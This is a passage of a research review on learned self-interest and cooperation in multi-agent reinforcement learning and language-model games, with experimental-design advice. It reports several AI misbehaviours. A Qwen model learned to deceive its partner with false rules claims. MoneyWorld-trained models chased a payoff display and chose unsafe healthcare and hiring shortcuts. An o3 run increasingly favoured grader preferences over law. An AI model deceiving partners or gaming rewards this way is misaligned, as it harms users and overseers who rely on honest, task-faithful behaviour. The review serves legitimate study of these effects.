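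Private hands did not prevent cooperation, because players could honestly tell each other what they held. More surprisingly, the greedy players usually told each other the truth about their hands too, and then asked for all the coins anyway. When they did, both knew enough to divide the coins well, so ignorance does not explain why they didn't.

Summing rewards is a stronger remedy than this game requires. Under the reward exchange described earlier, a player could keep up to ten elevenths of its own reward and still gain nothing by defecting.

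The experiment did not test Trust-and-Split with public hands, so it can't measure how much private hands added to the greed of players trained on their own reward. Private hands could have added little, though, because players in Split No-Comm, where values were public, also ended close to the greedy payoff.

Players trained on summed rewards learned to cooperate but were easy to exploit. When Piche and colleagues paired them with greedy players, the cooperators earned 17.5 per round and the greedy players 50.6. A cooperator that asked for all the coins whenever it had the winning hand would have earned 25, so these players must have given away some coins they should have claimed. Their training gave them no practice against greedy partners, because a partner with the same reward has no reason to lie or to take coins that are worth more to someone else.

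*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that some agents under evaluation gave up their own scores to help others. One proposed but unconfirmed explanation is that they were trained on group reward.

### What the partner teaches

Larger models with no training in these games were also too trusting. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model on its own reward against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They kept GPT-OSS-120B's weights fixed and ran it with little reasoning. The Qwen model did poorly at first, but began to exploit its partner after about 50 training steps. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such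 claims and used its reasoning for arithmetic. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, had a similar result.

Anyone who knows the rules of rock, paper, scissors can spot this deception, so it did not depend on a hidden hand. The greedy players were honest about their hands in self-play, but the same training on individual reward produced lies when a partner believed them.

### Advantage Alignment

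A player trained on its own reward can also learn to reciprocate if its learning rule accounts for how its partner will respond. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) derives such a learning rule by assuming that the partner learns to increase its own reward and picks actions by the same exp(βQ) rule as Barfuss and Mann's learners.

The derivation rests on the agent's influence over the partner's Q:

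1. What the partner can expect from an action depends partly on how the agent will treat it afterwards.
2. If an earlier round went well for the agent, the agent benefits from making the partner's behaviour in that round more attractive to the partner. If the round went badly, it benefits from making that behaviour less attractive.
3. The agent can do this by helping or harming the partner in later rounds.

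Let A¹(t) and A²(t) be the agent's and the partner's advantages in round t. Where an ordinary policy gradient weights the agent's action by A¹(t), Advantage Alignment uses

A¹(t) + βγ A²(t) Σ γ^(t−k) A¹(k)

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds k. With β = 0, this is the ordinary rule.

Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner. If the previous round had an advantage of +2 for the agent, cooperating gets a weight of −1 + 0.9 × 3 × 1.8, or about 3.9, and becomes more likely. If the previous round had an advantage of −2, the weight is about −5.9 and cooperating becomes less likely. The ordinary rule would give −1 in both cases. The added term works as follows:

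| | Action helps the partner | Action harms the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rounds went well for the agent | makes it more likely | makes it less likely |
| Earlier rounds went badly for the agent | makes it less likely | makes it more likely |

Duque and colleagues tested the rule on small networks in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. They also proved that LOLA, an earlier method that anticipates a partner's next learning step, contains a similar product of advantages. LOLA's complexity grows with the square of the number of weights, so it can't be used for language models. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for larger groups, in which the agent adds up the products for all the other players.

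The rule leaves each agent's reward unchanged, but it requires the other player's advantages during training, so the training program needs both players' rewards. Like the methods that estimate others' rewards, the rule uses information during training that the agents lack in play, when each model acts only on what it can observe.

#### Results with language models

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment in eight runs per game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and against a defector they lost little beyond the first round. In Split No-Comm, they earned 109.8 each in self-play, compared with 82.5 for two defectors and a maximum of 127.5. But against an unconditional cooperator they earned 134, more than they would have by cooperating fully.

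The results for Trust-and-Split cover all three kinds of training:

| Agent's average reward per round | Partner trained on own reward | Partner trained on summed rewards | Partner trained with Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on own reward** | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| **Trained on summed rewards** | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| **Trained with Advantage Alignment** | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

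Someone who cares only about their own agent's reward would never choose summed rewards from this table. The choice between the other two methods is a Stag Hunt. Advantage Alignment earns 11.6 more than ordinary training if the partner also has it, and 1.3 less if the partner is greedy. It is the better choice if the chance of meeting another Advantage Alignment agent is at least about one in ten.

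Piche and colleagues also took models trained with Advantage Alignment, stopped their learning, and trained new models against them with ordinary GRPO. The new models learned to cooperate, even though they had the same individual reward, private hands and learning rule as the models that became greedy in self-play. The difference was that their partner already answered greed with greed and did not change while they learned. Individual rewards and private information together were therefore not enough to make a model greedy.

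As in the partner-selection experiments, none of this requires any concern for the partner.

#### The runs that turned greedy

Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play. The eight runs averaged 41.6, so if those two earned 27.5 each, the other six must have averaged about 46. The overall average therefore understates how well the method does when it avoids greedy play.

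Piche and colleagues trace the poor runs to a technical fault. The probabilities that the training program assigned to the models' words stopped matching the ones the models had used to generate them. This led to bad updates, and the models' language began to drift and they ignored the required answer format. The rewards, observations and learning rule were the same as in the successful runs, so the greedy play here resulted from the training fault.

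Other parts of the training also affected the results. Advantage Alignment normally draws some opponents from a store of earlier versions of the model. Without the store, the models fell back to 82.7 in Split No-Comm, almost exactly the greedy payoff. In Trust-and-Split, removing the store did not lower their score, but they scored only 27.0 when training did not compare games that shared the same hands. Piche and colleagues say that learning in this last case stalled near the untrained model's level, although the average reward looks much like that of two committed defectors.

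The models turn greedy if β is too small, but if it is too large, they can raise the added term by making things go badly for themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. The method also has not yet transferred easily to other models. All three runs with Olmo 3, another open model, broke down into malformed output with the settings chosen for Qwen.

### A payoff display that made models greedier

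In the splitting games, players were about equally greedy whether information was public or private. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) describes a case in which seeing more made a model greedier. Che and Wu trained language models in MoneyWorld, a set of simulated tasks, with a display of the model's payoff, such as a balance or performance dashboard. These models learned to chase the displayed payoff in new domains at the expense of the real task, while models trained without the display stayed honest. When the experimenters rewrote the display, the models trained with it followed the new version.

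A podcast episode on the paper, *Why Letting an AI Watch Its Own Scoreboard Can Quietly Overwrite Its Safety* (2026), describes the design in more detail, though a language model wrote the script, so its figures are second-hand. Each task presents a workplace decision with several possible actions. Every action has a money value, which the training rewards, and a true quality, which the experimenters measure but do not reward. The action with the highest money value is a poor way to do the job.

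In one version, a model can tell from the descriptions which action pays most. Che and Wu trained some models with the balance display, some without it and some with the display showing random figures. All of them learned to choose the action that paid most, and true quality fell from about 8.5 to 3. The display made no measurable difference, and changing the balance it showed did not change the models' behavior. This result held for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

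In the other version, the lucrative kind of action changes from one episode to the next, and only the display identifies it. One episode might pay for speed and another for pleasing the customer. The choice then comes down to three options:

| Strategy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Read the display and take the action it favours | about 14 |
| Take the honest action | about 4 |
| Guess among the other actions | under 3 |

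Models trained with the display took the favoured action in 97 to 100 per cent of new cases. When the experimenters hid the display, the rate fell to about 10 per cent, and the models mostly went back to the honest action. The rate rose gradually as the experimenters made the display more informative.

The models trained without the display weren't necessarily less self-interested. A model that can't tell which action yields 14 can do no better than the 4 it gets from the honest action. Barfuss and Mann's uncertain agents cooperated for much the same reason, since they couldn't tell when defecting would yield more.

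#### From money tasks to safety decisions

Che and Wu also tested whether the habit would override behaviour the models had learned before this training. They trained the models on harmless money tasks, such as sales and tutoring, then gave them decisions in areas such as healthcare and hiring. The menu offered one safe action and several unsafe shortcuts, and the display favoured a shortcut. Before the money training, a model would send a worrying healthcare case for review. Afterwards, it marked the case as low priority to clear the queue.

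According to the podcast episode, the trained models always chose the unsafe action when they could see the display and the safe action when they couldn't. Hiding the display only suppressed the habit, since unsafe choices returned to 100 per cent as soon as the display came back.

In a stricter test, the safe action kept its usual payment and one unsafe action paid about three times as much. Models with the money training took the larger payment in all three runs when the display showed it, and in none when it was hidden. A model without that training took the displayed payment in one of three runs, or perhaps two in a longer test. The money training seems to have made models choose the unsafe action consistently rather than occasionally, though three runs are very few.

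The most striking percentages also come from an unusual kind of training that scores every available action, including those the model did not choose, so the model does not have to discover which actions are rewarded. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which scores only the chosen action, transfer to new tasks without safety content fell to between 77 and 83 per cent. One 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no effect until the experimenters made its choices more random. All the tasks were single multiple-choice decisions, which are very different from the work of an agent that uses open-ended tools for hours.

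#### Whether the models learned self-interest

This experiment comes closer than the games to testing for learned self-interest, because the models carried the behaviour into situations they hadn't been trained on, whereas Piche and colleagues changed the partner but kept the same game. However, MoneyWorld had only one agent, so the results concern a model putting its payoff before its assigned task, not taking reward from other learners.

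A simpler explanation may be that the models learned to do whatever the display favoured, without treating the number as their own benefit. Rewriting the display can't distinguish this habit from self-interest, because the model should follow the new version in either case. The experimenters could instead show a payoff that goes to somebody else. A model that pursues its own gain should ignore it, while one that has learned to follow the display should still take the favoured action.

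The display changed behaviour only when reading it raised the reward, so hiding a payoff from an agent will do little to change its behaviour if the agent can work out the payoff some other way.

OpenAI has found signs of a similar tendency in a model that learned about its rewards from documents. The researchers trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the graders used in reinforcement learning preferred one way of writing a program's loops, while European law required another. A second copy read documents with the two preferences swapped. If the first copy used the style its graders preferred 60 per cent of the time, and the second used that same style 45 per cent of the time, the 15-point gap would measure how far the model followed the graders' preference over the law. The researchers ran this test on successive stages of a reinforcement-learning run for o3, and the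 model increasingly followed the graders' preference as training went on.

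## Test environments that produce selfish-looking behaviour

In MoneyWorld, the payoff display determined whether a model looked greedy. The rules of a much simpler game can have the same effect, even when every agent sees the whole board and the payoffs never change. An experimenter who overlooks this may attribute behaviour that the environment produced to the agents' dispositions or their limited view.

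### Eight versions of one Stag Hunt

*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) turns the Stag Hunt into a game on a five-by-five grid with two agents, one stag and two plants. Both agents can see where everything is. If they are on the stag's square together, each gets 25. An agent that is there alone loses 1, and an agent that reaches a plant gets 2, whatever its partner does. An agent freezes after its first reward or loss, and the episode ends once both agents have frozen. Each agent therefore makes one choice per episode, much as in a payoff table.

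The experimenters kept these rewards and varied where the agents start, where the stag starts and how the stag moves. They trained two independent PPO learners on each of the eight variants, in five runs of four million steps. A pair that always hunted together would earn 50 per episode, and a pair that always foraged would earn 4.

| Agents start | Stag starts | Stag moves | What the pair earned |
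|---|---|---|---|
| in fixed corners | in the centre | towards the nearest agent | well above 4 |
| at random | in the centre | towards the nearest agent | well above 4 |
| in fixed corners | at random | towards the nearest agent | well above 4 |
| at random | at random | towards the nearest agent | well above 4 |
| in fixed corners | at random | at random | well above 4 |
| in fixed corners | in the centre | at random | rarely above 4 |
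| at random | in the centre | at random | rarely above 4 |
| at random | at random | at random | rarely above 4 |

Yasir and colleagues report the agents' rewards but not how often they hunted. Still, a pair whose reward averages 4 or less can hardly ever have hunted together. In the other five variants, the agents mixed hunting with foraging, and their rewards never settled at 50.

The paper's explanation is that complexity pushes learners towards the worse outcome, but the table supports a narrower claim, that all three failures occurred when the stag moved at random. The number of random features doesn't predict failure, since agents failed when only the stag's movement was random and succeeded when its starting square was random as well.

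The agents in the failed variants were capable of hunting. When the experimenters first trained them with no reward for plants and then restored that reward, pairs earned about 17 to 31 per episode. Without that first stage, neither a search for better settings nor twelve times as much training got them to hunt instead of forage.

An agent that cared only about its own reward should prefer a joint hunt, which gives it 25, to a plant, which gives it 2. Selfishness therefore doesn't explain why the foragers don't hunt, although an observer could easily describe them as unwilling to cooperate. Impatience doesn't explain it either, because with the discount factor of 0.99 used here, a joint hunt would have to take about 250 steps longer than reaching a plant before it was worth less.

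In a control experiment, a single PPO policy moved both agents and learned from their combined reward. It still ended up foraging in the same three variants. This learner had a full view and no partner to exploit or distrust, so neither selfishness nor partial observation is needed to produce the behaviour.

### How a partner's mistakes favour the safe option

An independent learner judges an action by its average reward across whatever its partner does. Suppose that when an agent steps onto the stag's square, its partner is there with probability p. Hunting then earns 25 with probability p and −1 otherwise, for an average of 26p − 1. This beats the 2 from a plant if p is above 3/26, or about 12 per cent.

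Early in training, the partner wanders. If it is equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares, p is 4 per cent and hunting earns an average of 0.04, so the agent is right to prefer plants. But the partner is also learning to prefer plants, and once both head for them, neither has much chance to learn what a joint hunt earns. A stag that walks towards the agents makes it easier for them to meet on its square, and one that wanders makes it harder, which probably explains much of the pattern in the table. A single policy that controls both agents has the same difficulty at first, because it starts by moving both more or less at random.

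Yasir and colleagues call mutual foraging the "risk-dominant" equilibrium. The term normally means the choice that does better against a partner who is equally likely to hunt or forage, and by that standard hunting is risk-dominant, since it would earn 12 on average. Yasir and colleagues also measured payoff tables for the three failed variants by pairing trained hunters and foragers, and in these, hunting is the better choice if the partner is a hunter more than about 10 to 19 per cent of the time. The payoffs make hunting attractive, but the agents fail because an untrained partner so rarely completes a hunt.

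Researchers call this effect relative overgeneralization. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it with two agents that always receive the same reward. Each agent moves between four positions. The pair does best when both are at position 2, but if one of them strays to position 1 or 3, both lose 10. Being at position 4 together gives a smaller reward, but a stray move from there does less damage. Ordinary learners spent most of their time at position 4. The experimenters calculated the value of every action exactly, so unlucky samples can't have been the cause.

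The experimenters then made the learners give extra weight to an action's best possible results instead of taking a plain average. These learners mostly went to position 2. Since the rewards and the view were unchanged, the averaging must have caused the earlier caution. The effect varies between tasks. When two agents had to balance a ball on a table, the same change raised the average score only from 167.1 to 169.2.

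In a game with separate rewards, an agent that avoids relying on an erratic partner looks selfish. Some of the lone captures in Wolfpack may be an example. Leibo and colleagues had agents pick one of eight actions at random 10 per cent of the time, even at the end of training. A partner that had learned a perfect 20-step route to the prey would therefore complete it without a wrong move only about 16 per cent of the time. One wrong move doesn't ruin a hunt, but each wolf was learning whether to wait for a partner that behaved more erratically than the policy that partner had learned.

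### Whether a benchmark hides anything that matters

A benchmark can also mislead when the information it hides is unimportant. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge was for years a popular test of cooperation under partial observation. Each agent controls one army unit, sees only what is near it, and fights alongside its teammates against the game's built-in opponent. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) trained policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity number.

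These blind policies did as well as normal ones on several easier maps and won a fair share of battles on some hard ones. Training failed to produce a good blind policy on only four maps. The armies started with the same units in the same places every time, so a team could often win by repeating a memorised sequence of moves.

Ellis and colleagues call partial observation "meaningful" when one agent observes something that bears on another agent's choice, and the other agent neither knows it nor can infer it from its own observation. A hidden fact that no agent can discover doesn't count, because it can't help anyone. Their replacement benchmark, SMACv2, randomises the teams and starting positions, and policies that act without observing the game fail on it. That shows agents need their own observations, but not that they need to know what others see. *AgentMixer* (2024) reports that on SMACv2,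 policies with partial views did about as well as one with access to the full state.

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of audit to 37 scenarios. No efficient algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP, because each agent has to guess what its teammates have seen, but a particular benchmark may be much easier than the worst case.

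The experimenters trained independent PPO and MAPPO agents, with and without memory, ten times each. They counted memory as useful if it reliably raised the reward and the agents' actions depended on their history as well as on the current observation. To find out whether private information mattered, they estimated

I(hᵢ ; aⱼ | hⱼ)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are what agents i and j have each observed and done so far, including their current observations, and aⱼ is agent j's next action. The quantity is zero if agent i's history adds nothing to what agent j's own history reveals about that action. Because such estimates are rarely exactly zero, the experimenters compared them with estimates from the same data after shuffling the actions.

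| Benchmark | Task | Memory raises reward | Teammate's information helps predict actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | particles that signal to each other or spread out over landmarks | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | StarCraft-style battles | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, newer maps | battles modelled on SMACv2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | robots whose joints belong to different agents | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
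| Hanabi | a card game in which players can't see their own cards | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | cooking together in full view | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | cooking together with hidden information | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Memory was useful in 16 of the 37 scenarios, or exactly half if we exclude Overcooked V1, where agents see everything. The policies depended on history to some degree in all 37, so agents often track the past without benefiting from it.

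These figures describe what two algorithms learned, and the tasks may require more. Hanabi is a standard example of a game that depends on hidden information, but Tessera and colleagues found no reliable benefit from memory there because their agents failed to use it well. The measures can also overstate how much a task depends on hidden information. The private-information measure flagged one layout of Overcooked V1, where nothing is hidden. A gain from memory doesn't prove that the agent has inferred anything hidden either, because an agent with memory can also count steps, which is nearly all that the blind StarCraft policies needed.

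All of these are team tasks with a shared reward, so none of them can show self-interest. But the same problem would affect a social dilemma. Agents with a narrow view and agents with a full view could behave equally selfishly because the narrow view hid nothing the agents needed, so this result wouldn't show that partial observation has no effect on selfishness. The commons game may have this problem, since an agent facing a small patch already sees every apple that affects the patch's regrowth.

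### What the input lets a learner tell apart

How an experimenter encodes an observation can matter as much as what the observation includes. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026), 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid each play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours. One deep Q-network chooses every agent's moves. Its input for each agent is five bits, which record the last moves of that agent and its neighbours.

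With the payoffs fixed, agents that acted more randomly during training cooperated less afterwards. The experimenters tested every group at the same low level of randomness, so random moves during the test alone don't explain the difference. As exploration in training increased, the network's value estimates for cooperating and defecting also moved closer together, until they were almost equal. The agents that had explored most therefore had not learned a strong preference for defection, even though they cooperated least.

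Weng and Lee then added two numbers to the input, the current level of randomness and how far training had progressed. With both, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased, and rose slightly. Either number alone helped only over part of the range. Neither contains information about the neighbours' moves or payoffs. They probably help because the right estimate for the same five bits depends on whether the neighbours are acting half at random or have settled down, and the network can't distinguish these cases from the bits alone.

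The experimenters also split the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, and concluded that sharing one network was part of the cause. That evidence is weaker, because the separate groups cooperated far less to begin with. The experimenters had to set the threshold for collapse at 15 per cent cooperation for the groups, compared with 55 per cent for the single network.

Discretisation, which sorts continuous readings into a few bins, raises a similar concern. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) placed 640 agents on a ring of 64 patches. Some agents produce a resource, all of them consume it, and crowding reduces everyone's payoff. Whether an agent produces is fixed, so it learns only where to move. It observes six quantities, each sorted into three levels, which gives 729 possible observations. A patch with 13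 agents falls into the same occupancy level as one with 40.

When producers and consumers learned at equal rates, they crowded together, and their total payoff fell to 1,977, compared with 2,199 for agents that moved at random. They may have been unable to tell a busy patch from an overcrowded one, which could easily be mistaken for indifference to the harm their crowding did.

The coding was probably not the cause here. The main results held when Zhang and Zhao used a coding with 225 possible observations, and in the two conditions they tested with 675. When they kept the original coding but penalised each agent during training for the crowding it imposed on others, the total payoff, excluding the penalty, rose to 2,203. The agents could therefore observe enough to spread out, but their original rewards gave them too little incentive to do so.

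Herding was a less robust result. When producers learned four times as fast as consumers, the crowd moved around the ring in bands in all ten runs. With longer training at one pair of learning rates, the bands repeatedly disappeared and came back, so results from the first stopping point alone might have made herding look like a stable tendency.

### Large fines and changing rewards

The size of a penalty can distort a comparison between groups. Hughes and colleagues used a fine of 50 in Cleanup and Harvest, and *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the same fine. The original commons game used a 25-step time-out, during which an agent could miss at most 25 apples, one per step, so the fine is at least twice as severe.

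The ordinary learners that Mohamed and colleagues trained in Commons Harvest earned a total of 211, and five more hits would have made it negative. Agents with a low total may have harvested carefully and lost their reward to fines, so the total alone doesn't show that they stripped the map. Agents may also learn to stay apart mainly to avoid being hit, which an observer could mistake for restraint or unwillingness to cooperate.

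Comparisons between papers carry the same risk, because games with the same name can have different rules. The Harvest game in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* still uses a 25-step time-out, and being hit does not directly affect reward. If its agents fire more often than agents in a version that penalises firing, that penalty may be the only reason for the difference.

The main experiments in that paper changed the rewards during training. One of the methods tested, MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange), has agents exchange tokens of a fixed size x, which count towards their rewards. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, the tokens have this effect:

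| Agent's reward | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1 + 2x | −3 + x |
| **Agent defects** | 0 − x | −2 |

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting against a cooperator if x is 1/3 or more, and against a defector if x is 1 or more. The experimenters set x = 1, which is just enough for both cases. In one condition, they then multiplied the game's payoffs by a factor that rose steadily from 1 to 5. The game remained a Prisoner's Dilemma throughout, but by the end x would have had to be 5 for cooperating to be as good as defecting in both cases.

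Cooperation among the MATE agents deteriorated because the gain from defecting had grown while the token stayed the same size. Someone who saw only the cooperation rate might wrongly conclude that the agents had become more selfish with experience, or that their earlier cooperation had been superficial. The change in rewards made no difference to ordinary learners without tokens, because the training program rescaled their returns to the same average and spread in every round of training.

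## Experiments that separate learned self-interest from artefacts

An agent that withholds something its partner needs may be following its own reward, or it may have failed to learn. In a single game, the two can look identical. To tell them apart, an experimenter must vary the reward, the information, the memory and the partner separately within one task. The task below illustrates how to do this but is not a published experiment. It extends Malenfant and Richards's shared-key task by slightly reducing an agent's reward when it helps.

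### A key that costs something to give away

This experiment keeps the original rewards, so an agent gets 0.5 for opening its own door and each agent gets another 1.0 once both doors are open. But an agent now loses 0.05 the first time it drops the key after opening its door. Keeping a used key could only be a mistake in the original task, but with this penalty it can be the better choice.

Dropping a key changes the agent's own reward by p × 1.0 − 0.05 on average, where p is the probability that the partner uses the key. If the partner uses it 3 per cent of the time, the agent loses 0.02 on average. With a scripted partner, a fixed program that always fetches the key and opens its door, the agent gains 0.95.

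Under a shared reward, each agent gets half of the pair's total. The partner's success adds 2.5 to that total (0.5 for its door and 1.0 for each agent), so dropping the key is worth (2.5p − 0.05)/2 to each agent.

| Chance that the partner uses the key | Value of dropping, individual reward | Value of dropping, shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| 3% | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 10% | +0.05 | +0.10 |
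| 100% | +0.95 | +1.23 |

Dropping the key becomes worthwhile at 5 per cent under the individual reward and at 2 per cent under the shared one. Between those values, an agent that maximises its individual reward should keep the key, and one that maximises the shared reward should drop it. With the scripted partner, both should drop it. An agent that keeps the key there gives up 1.0 to save 0.05, so it has failed to learn to maximise even its individual reward.

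These figures do not include discounting. If the bonus arrives 40 steps after the drop and γ is 0.99, the gain with a scripted partner falls to about 0.62 and the two thresholds rise to about 7.5 and 3 per cent. An experimenter would need to measure the real delay before choosing the cost.

### Six reasons an agent might keep the key

Each explanation suggests a check of its own.

- The agent may have an own-reward incentive to keep the key. It should then start dropping it once p passes the threshold, which the experimenter can test with scripted partners that use the key at fixed rates of 1, 3, 10 and 100 per cent.
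- Credit assignment may have failed because the bonus comes too long after the drop. With the scripted partner, the experimenter can pay the bonus at the moment of the drop. The agent would have received it anyway, so only the delay changes. If the agent now learns to drop the key, the delay was the obstacle.
- The agent may lack memory. When it holds the key and its own door is out of view, it can't tell whether it has already opened that door, and the same picture calls for holding the key in one case and dropping it in the other. An indicator that shows whether its door is open should then help about as much as memory does.
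- It may have explored too little. The experimenter can force a drop in a tenth of the training episodes, stop forcing it, and see whether the agent carries on.
- The partner may not have learned to use the key. This overlaps with the first explanation, because a clumsy partner is what makes dropping unprofitable. Removing the 0.05 cost separates them. Dropping then pays at any p above zero, so an agent that still keeps the key has no incentive to do so.
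- The agent may have learned self-interest. During training this predicts the same behaviour as an own-reward incentive, and only new situations can tell the two apart.

In the original task, Malenfant and Richards kept VDN and QMIX agents acting randomly for longer. The agents avoided their usual collapse but did only about as well as agents that moved at random throughout. This is a little evidence against exploration as the whole cause, though agents still acting randomly when tested may have learned more than their behaviour shows.

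### What a scripted partner can and cannot isolate

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) used scripts in this way with language models. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete tasks. The sender neither lost nor gained anything by sending a piece, and every copy had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. In one condition, a script made all the requests, so the models mainly had to answer them. In another, a script answered every request truthfully, so the models only had to request pieces and submit finished work. Scores are percentages of what a perfect group achieved.

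| Model | No script | Script makes the requests | Script answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when it only had to ask, so it understood the task, but a group of o3 copies failed when they had to answer each other. Self-interest doesn't explain why the copies withheld answers either, because a model that cared only about its own payoff would have been indifferent to sending them. GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both conditions, which points to a lack of skill.

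The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that withhold, but without a script it had a response rate of about 95 per cent. Its score fell only when the script took over the requests and asked every holder for every missing piece in every round. The model may have coped badly with so many messages. A script could also have unintended effects in the key task, where a scripted partner that waited beside the agent would change what the agent sees. It would be better to have the script replay a trained partner's movements until the key is on the floor, and only then fetch it.

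Experiments with people have used computerised partners for a similar purpose. In *public-goods games*, each player chooses how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* separately controlled whether people could learn from their own payoffs and whether they could respond to what their groupmates gave. Contributions fell most when players could see their own payoffs, whether or not they could also see their groupmates' contributions. Most players also showed confusion about the payoffs when their groupmates were computers. Much of the apparent altruism was therefore a mistake that players corrected as they learned, whereas a mistake in the key task looks selfish.

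### Four factors and sixteen conditions

The full design crosses four factors with two settings each:

- The reward is individual or shared.
- Drops are visible or hidden. In the visible condition, each agent's observation includes one extra number that is 1 if its partner has dropped the key in this episode and 0 otherwise.
- The agents have memory or they don't.
- The partner is learning too, or it is a script that always uses a dropped key.

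This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions. The main measure is how often an agent keeps the key after opening its own door while its partner's door is still shut. The table shows how key-keeping should change under each explanation when the experimenter alters one factor.

| Explanation | Individual to shared reward | Learning to scripted partner | No memory to memory | Hidden to visible drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
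| Own-reward incentive | falls if p is between the thresholds | falls to near zero | little change | falls if p crosses a threshold |
| Failed credit assignment | little change | falls partly, since success is less rare | may fall | little change |
| Missing memory | little change | stays high without memory | falls sharply | little change |
| Too little exploration | little change | stays high if the agent never tries a drop | little change | little change |
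| Partner that has not learned | little change | falls sharply | falls if the partner needs memory | falls under both rewards |
| Learned self-interest | as for own-reward incentive | as for own-reward incentive | little change | as for own-reward incentive |

Several causes can operate at once, and some rows differ only in degree. The scripted-partner column is the most useful for telling them apart. A scripted partner removes the agent's incentive to keep the key under either reward, so any key-keeping that remains must come from the learner. As the last row shows, sixteen training conditions can establish that agents follow their own reward, but not that they would keep favouring their own payoff elsewhere.

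### Why the claim concerns an interaction

Suppose agents keep the key more often when drops are hidden. That alone doesn't show that hiding information makes them self-interested, because agents with a shared reward might be affected just as much, and they have no separate interest to serve. The claim needs hiding to have a larger effect under the individual reward. If K is the percentage of cases in which agents keep the key, the quantity of interest is

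[K(individual, hidden) − K(individual, visible)] − [K(shared, hidden) − K(shared, visible)]

Statisticians call this an interaction. If the four values were 80, 40, 30 and 20 per cent, hiding drops would add 40 percentage points under the individual reward and 10 under the shared one, so the interaction would be 30 points.

The payoffs could produce such an interaction. Suppose a partner uses the key 10 per cent of the time when it is told about the drop and 3 per cent when it isn't. Under the individual reward, hiding the drop turns a gain of 0.05 into a loss of 0.02, so the agent should stop dropping the key. Under the shared reward, the value falls from 0.10 to 0.01 but stays positive. Hidden information would then make behaviour look more selfish only where rewards are separate, because dropping the key would be less likely to earn the agent a reward. The scripted partner can test this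 account because it uses the key whether or not it is told. With that partner, the interaction should disappear. If it doesn't, hiding drops must be affecting how the agents learn.

Concluding that an effect differs between two rewards because it is significant under only one of them is a common error. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists it among the reasons so many underpowered studies of interactions seem to succeed. If hiding drops raised key-keeping by 12 points, give or take 10, under the individual reward and by 8 points, give or take 10, under the shared one, only the first effect would be significant. But the difference between them would be 4 points, give or take 14, which is not significant.

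The sign of the interaction could also depend on whether the experimenter measures changes in percentage points or in odds, so the scale should be chosen beforehand. A rise from 90 to 98 per cent is smaller in percentage points than a rise from 50 to 60, but much larger in odds (9 to 49, compared with 1 to 1.5). If agents keep the key almost every time in every condition, as MAPPO agents did in the original task, the rates cannot differ enough to show an interaction. The plain policy-gradient learner, which sometimes succeeded, is a better choice.

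#### How many runs it takes

Interactions are often expensive to detect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that in a balanced experiment the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of an average effect. How much this matters depends on the pattern of the results:

| Effect of hiding, individual reward | Effect of hiding, shared reward | Average effect | Interaction | Runs needed, relative to the average effect |
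|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 0 points | 20 | 40 | same |
| 30 points | 10 points | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 25 points | 15 points | 20 | 10 | 16 times |

In the last case, an experiment with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10 per cent chance of detecting the interaction. Estimates of the interaction that reach significance are on average more than three times too large.

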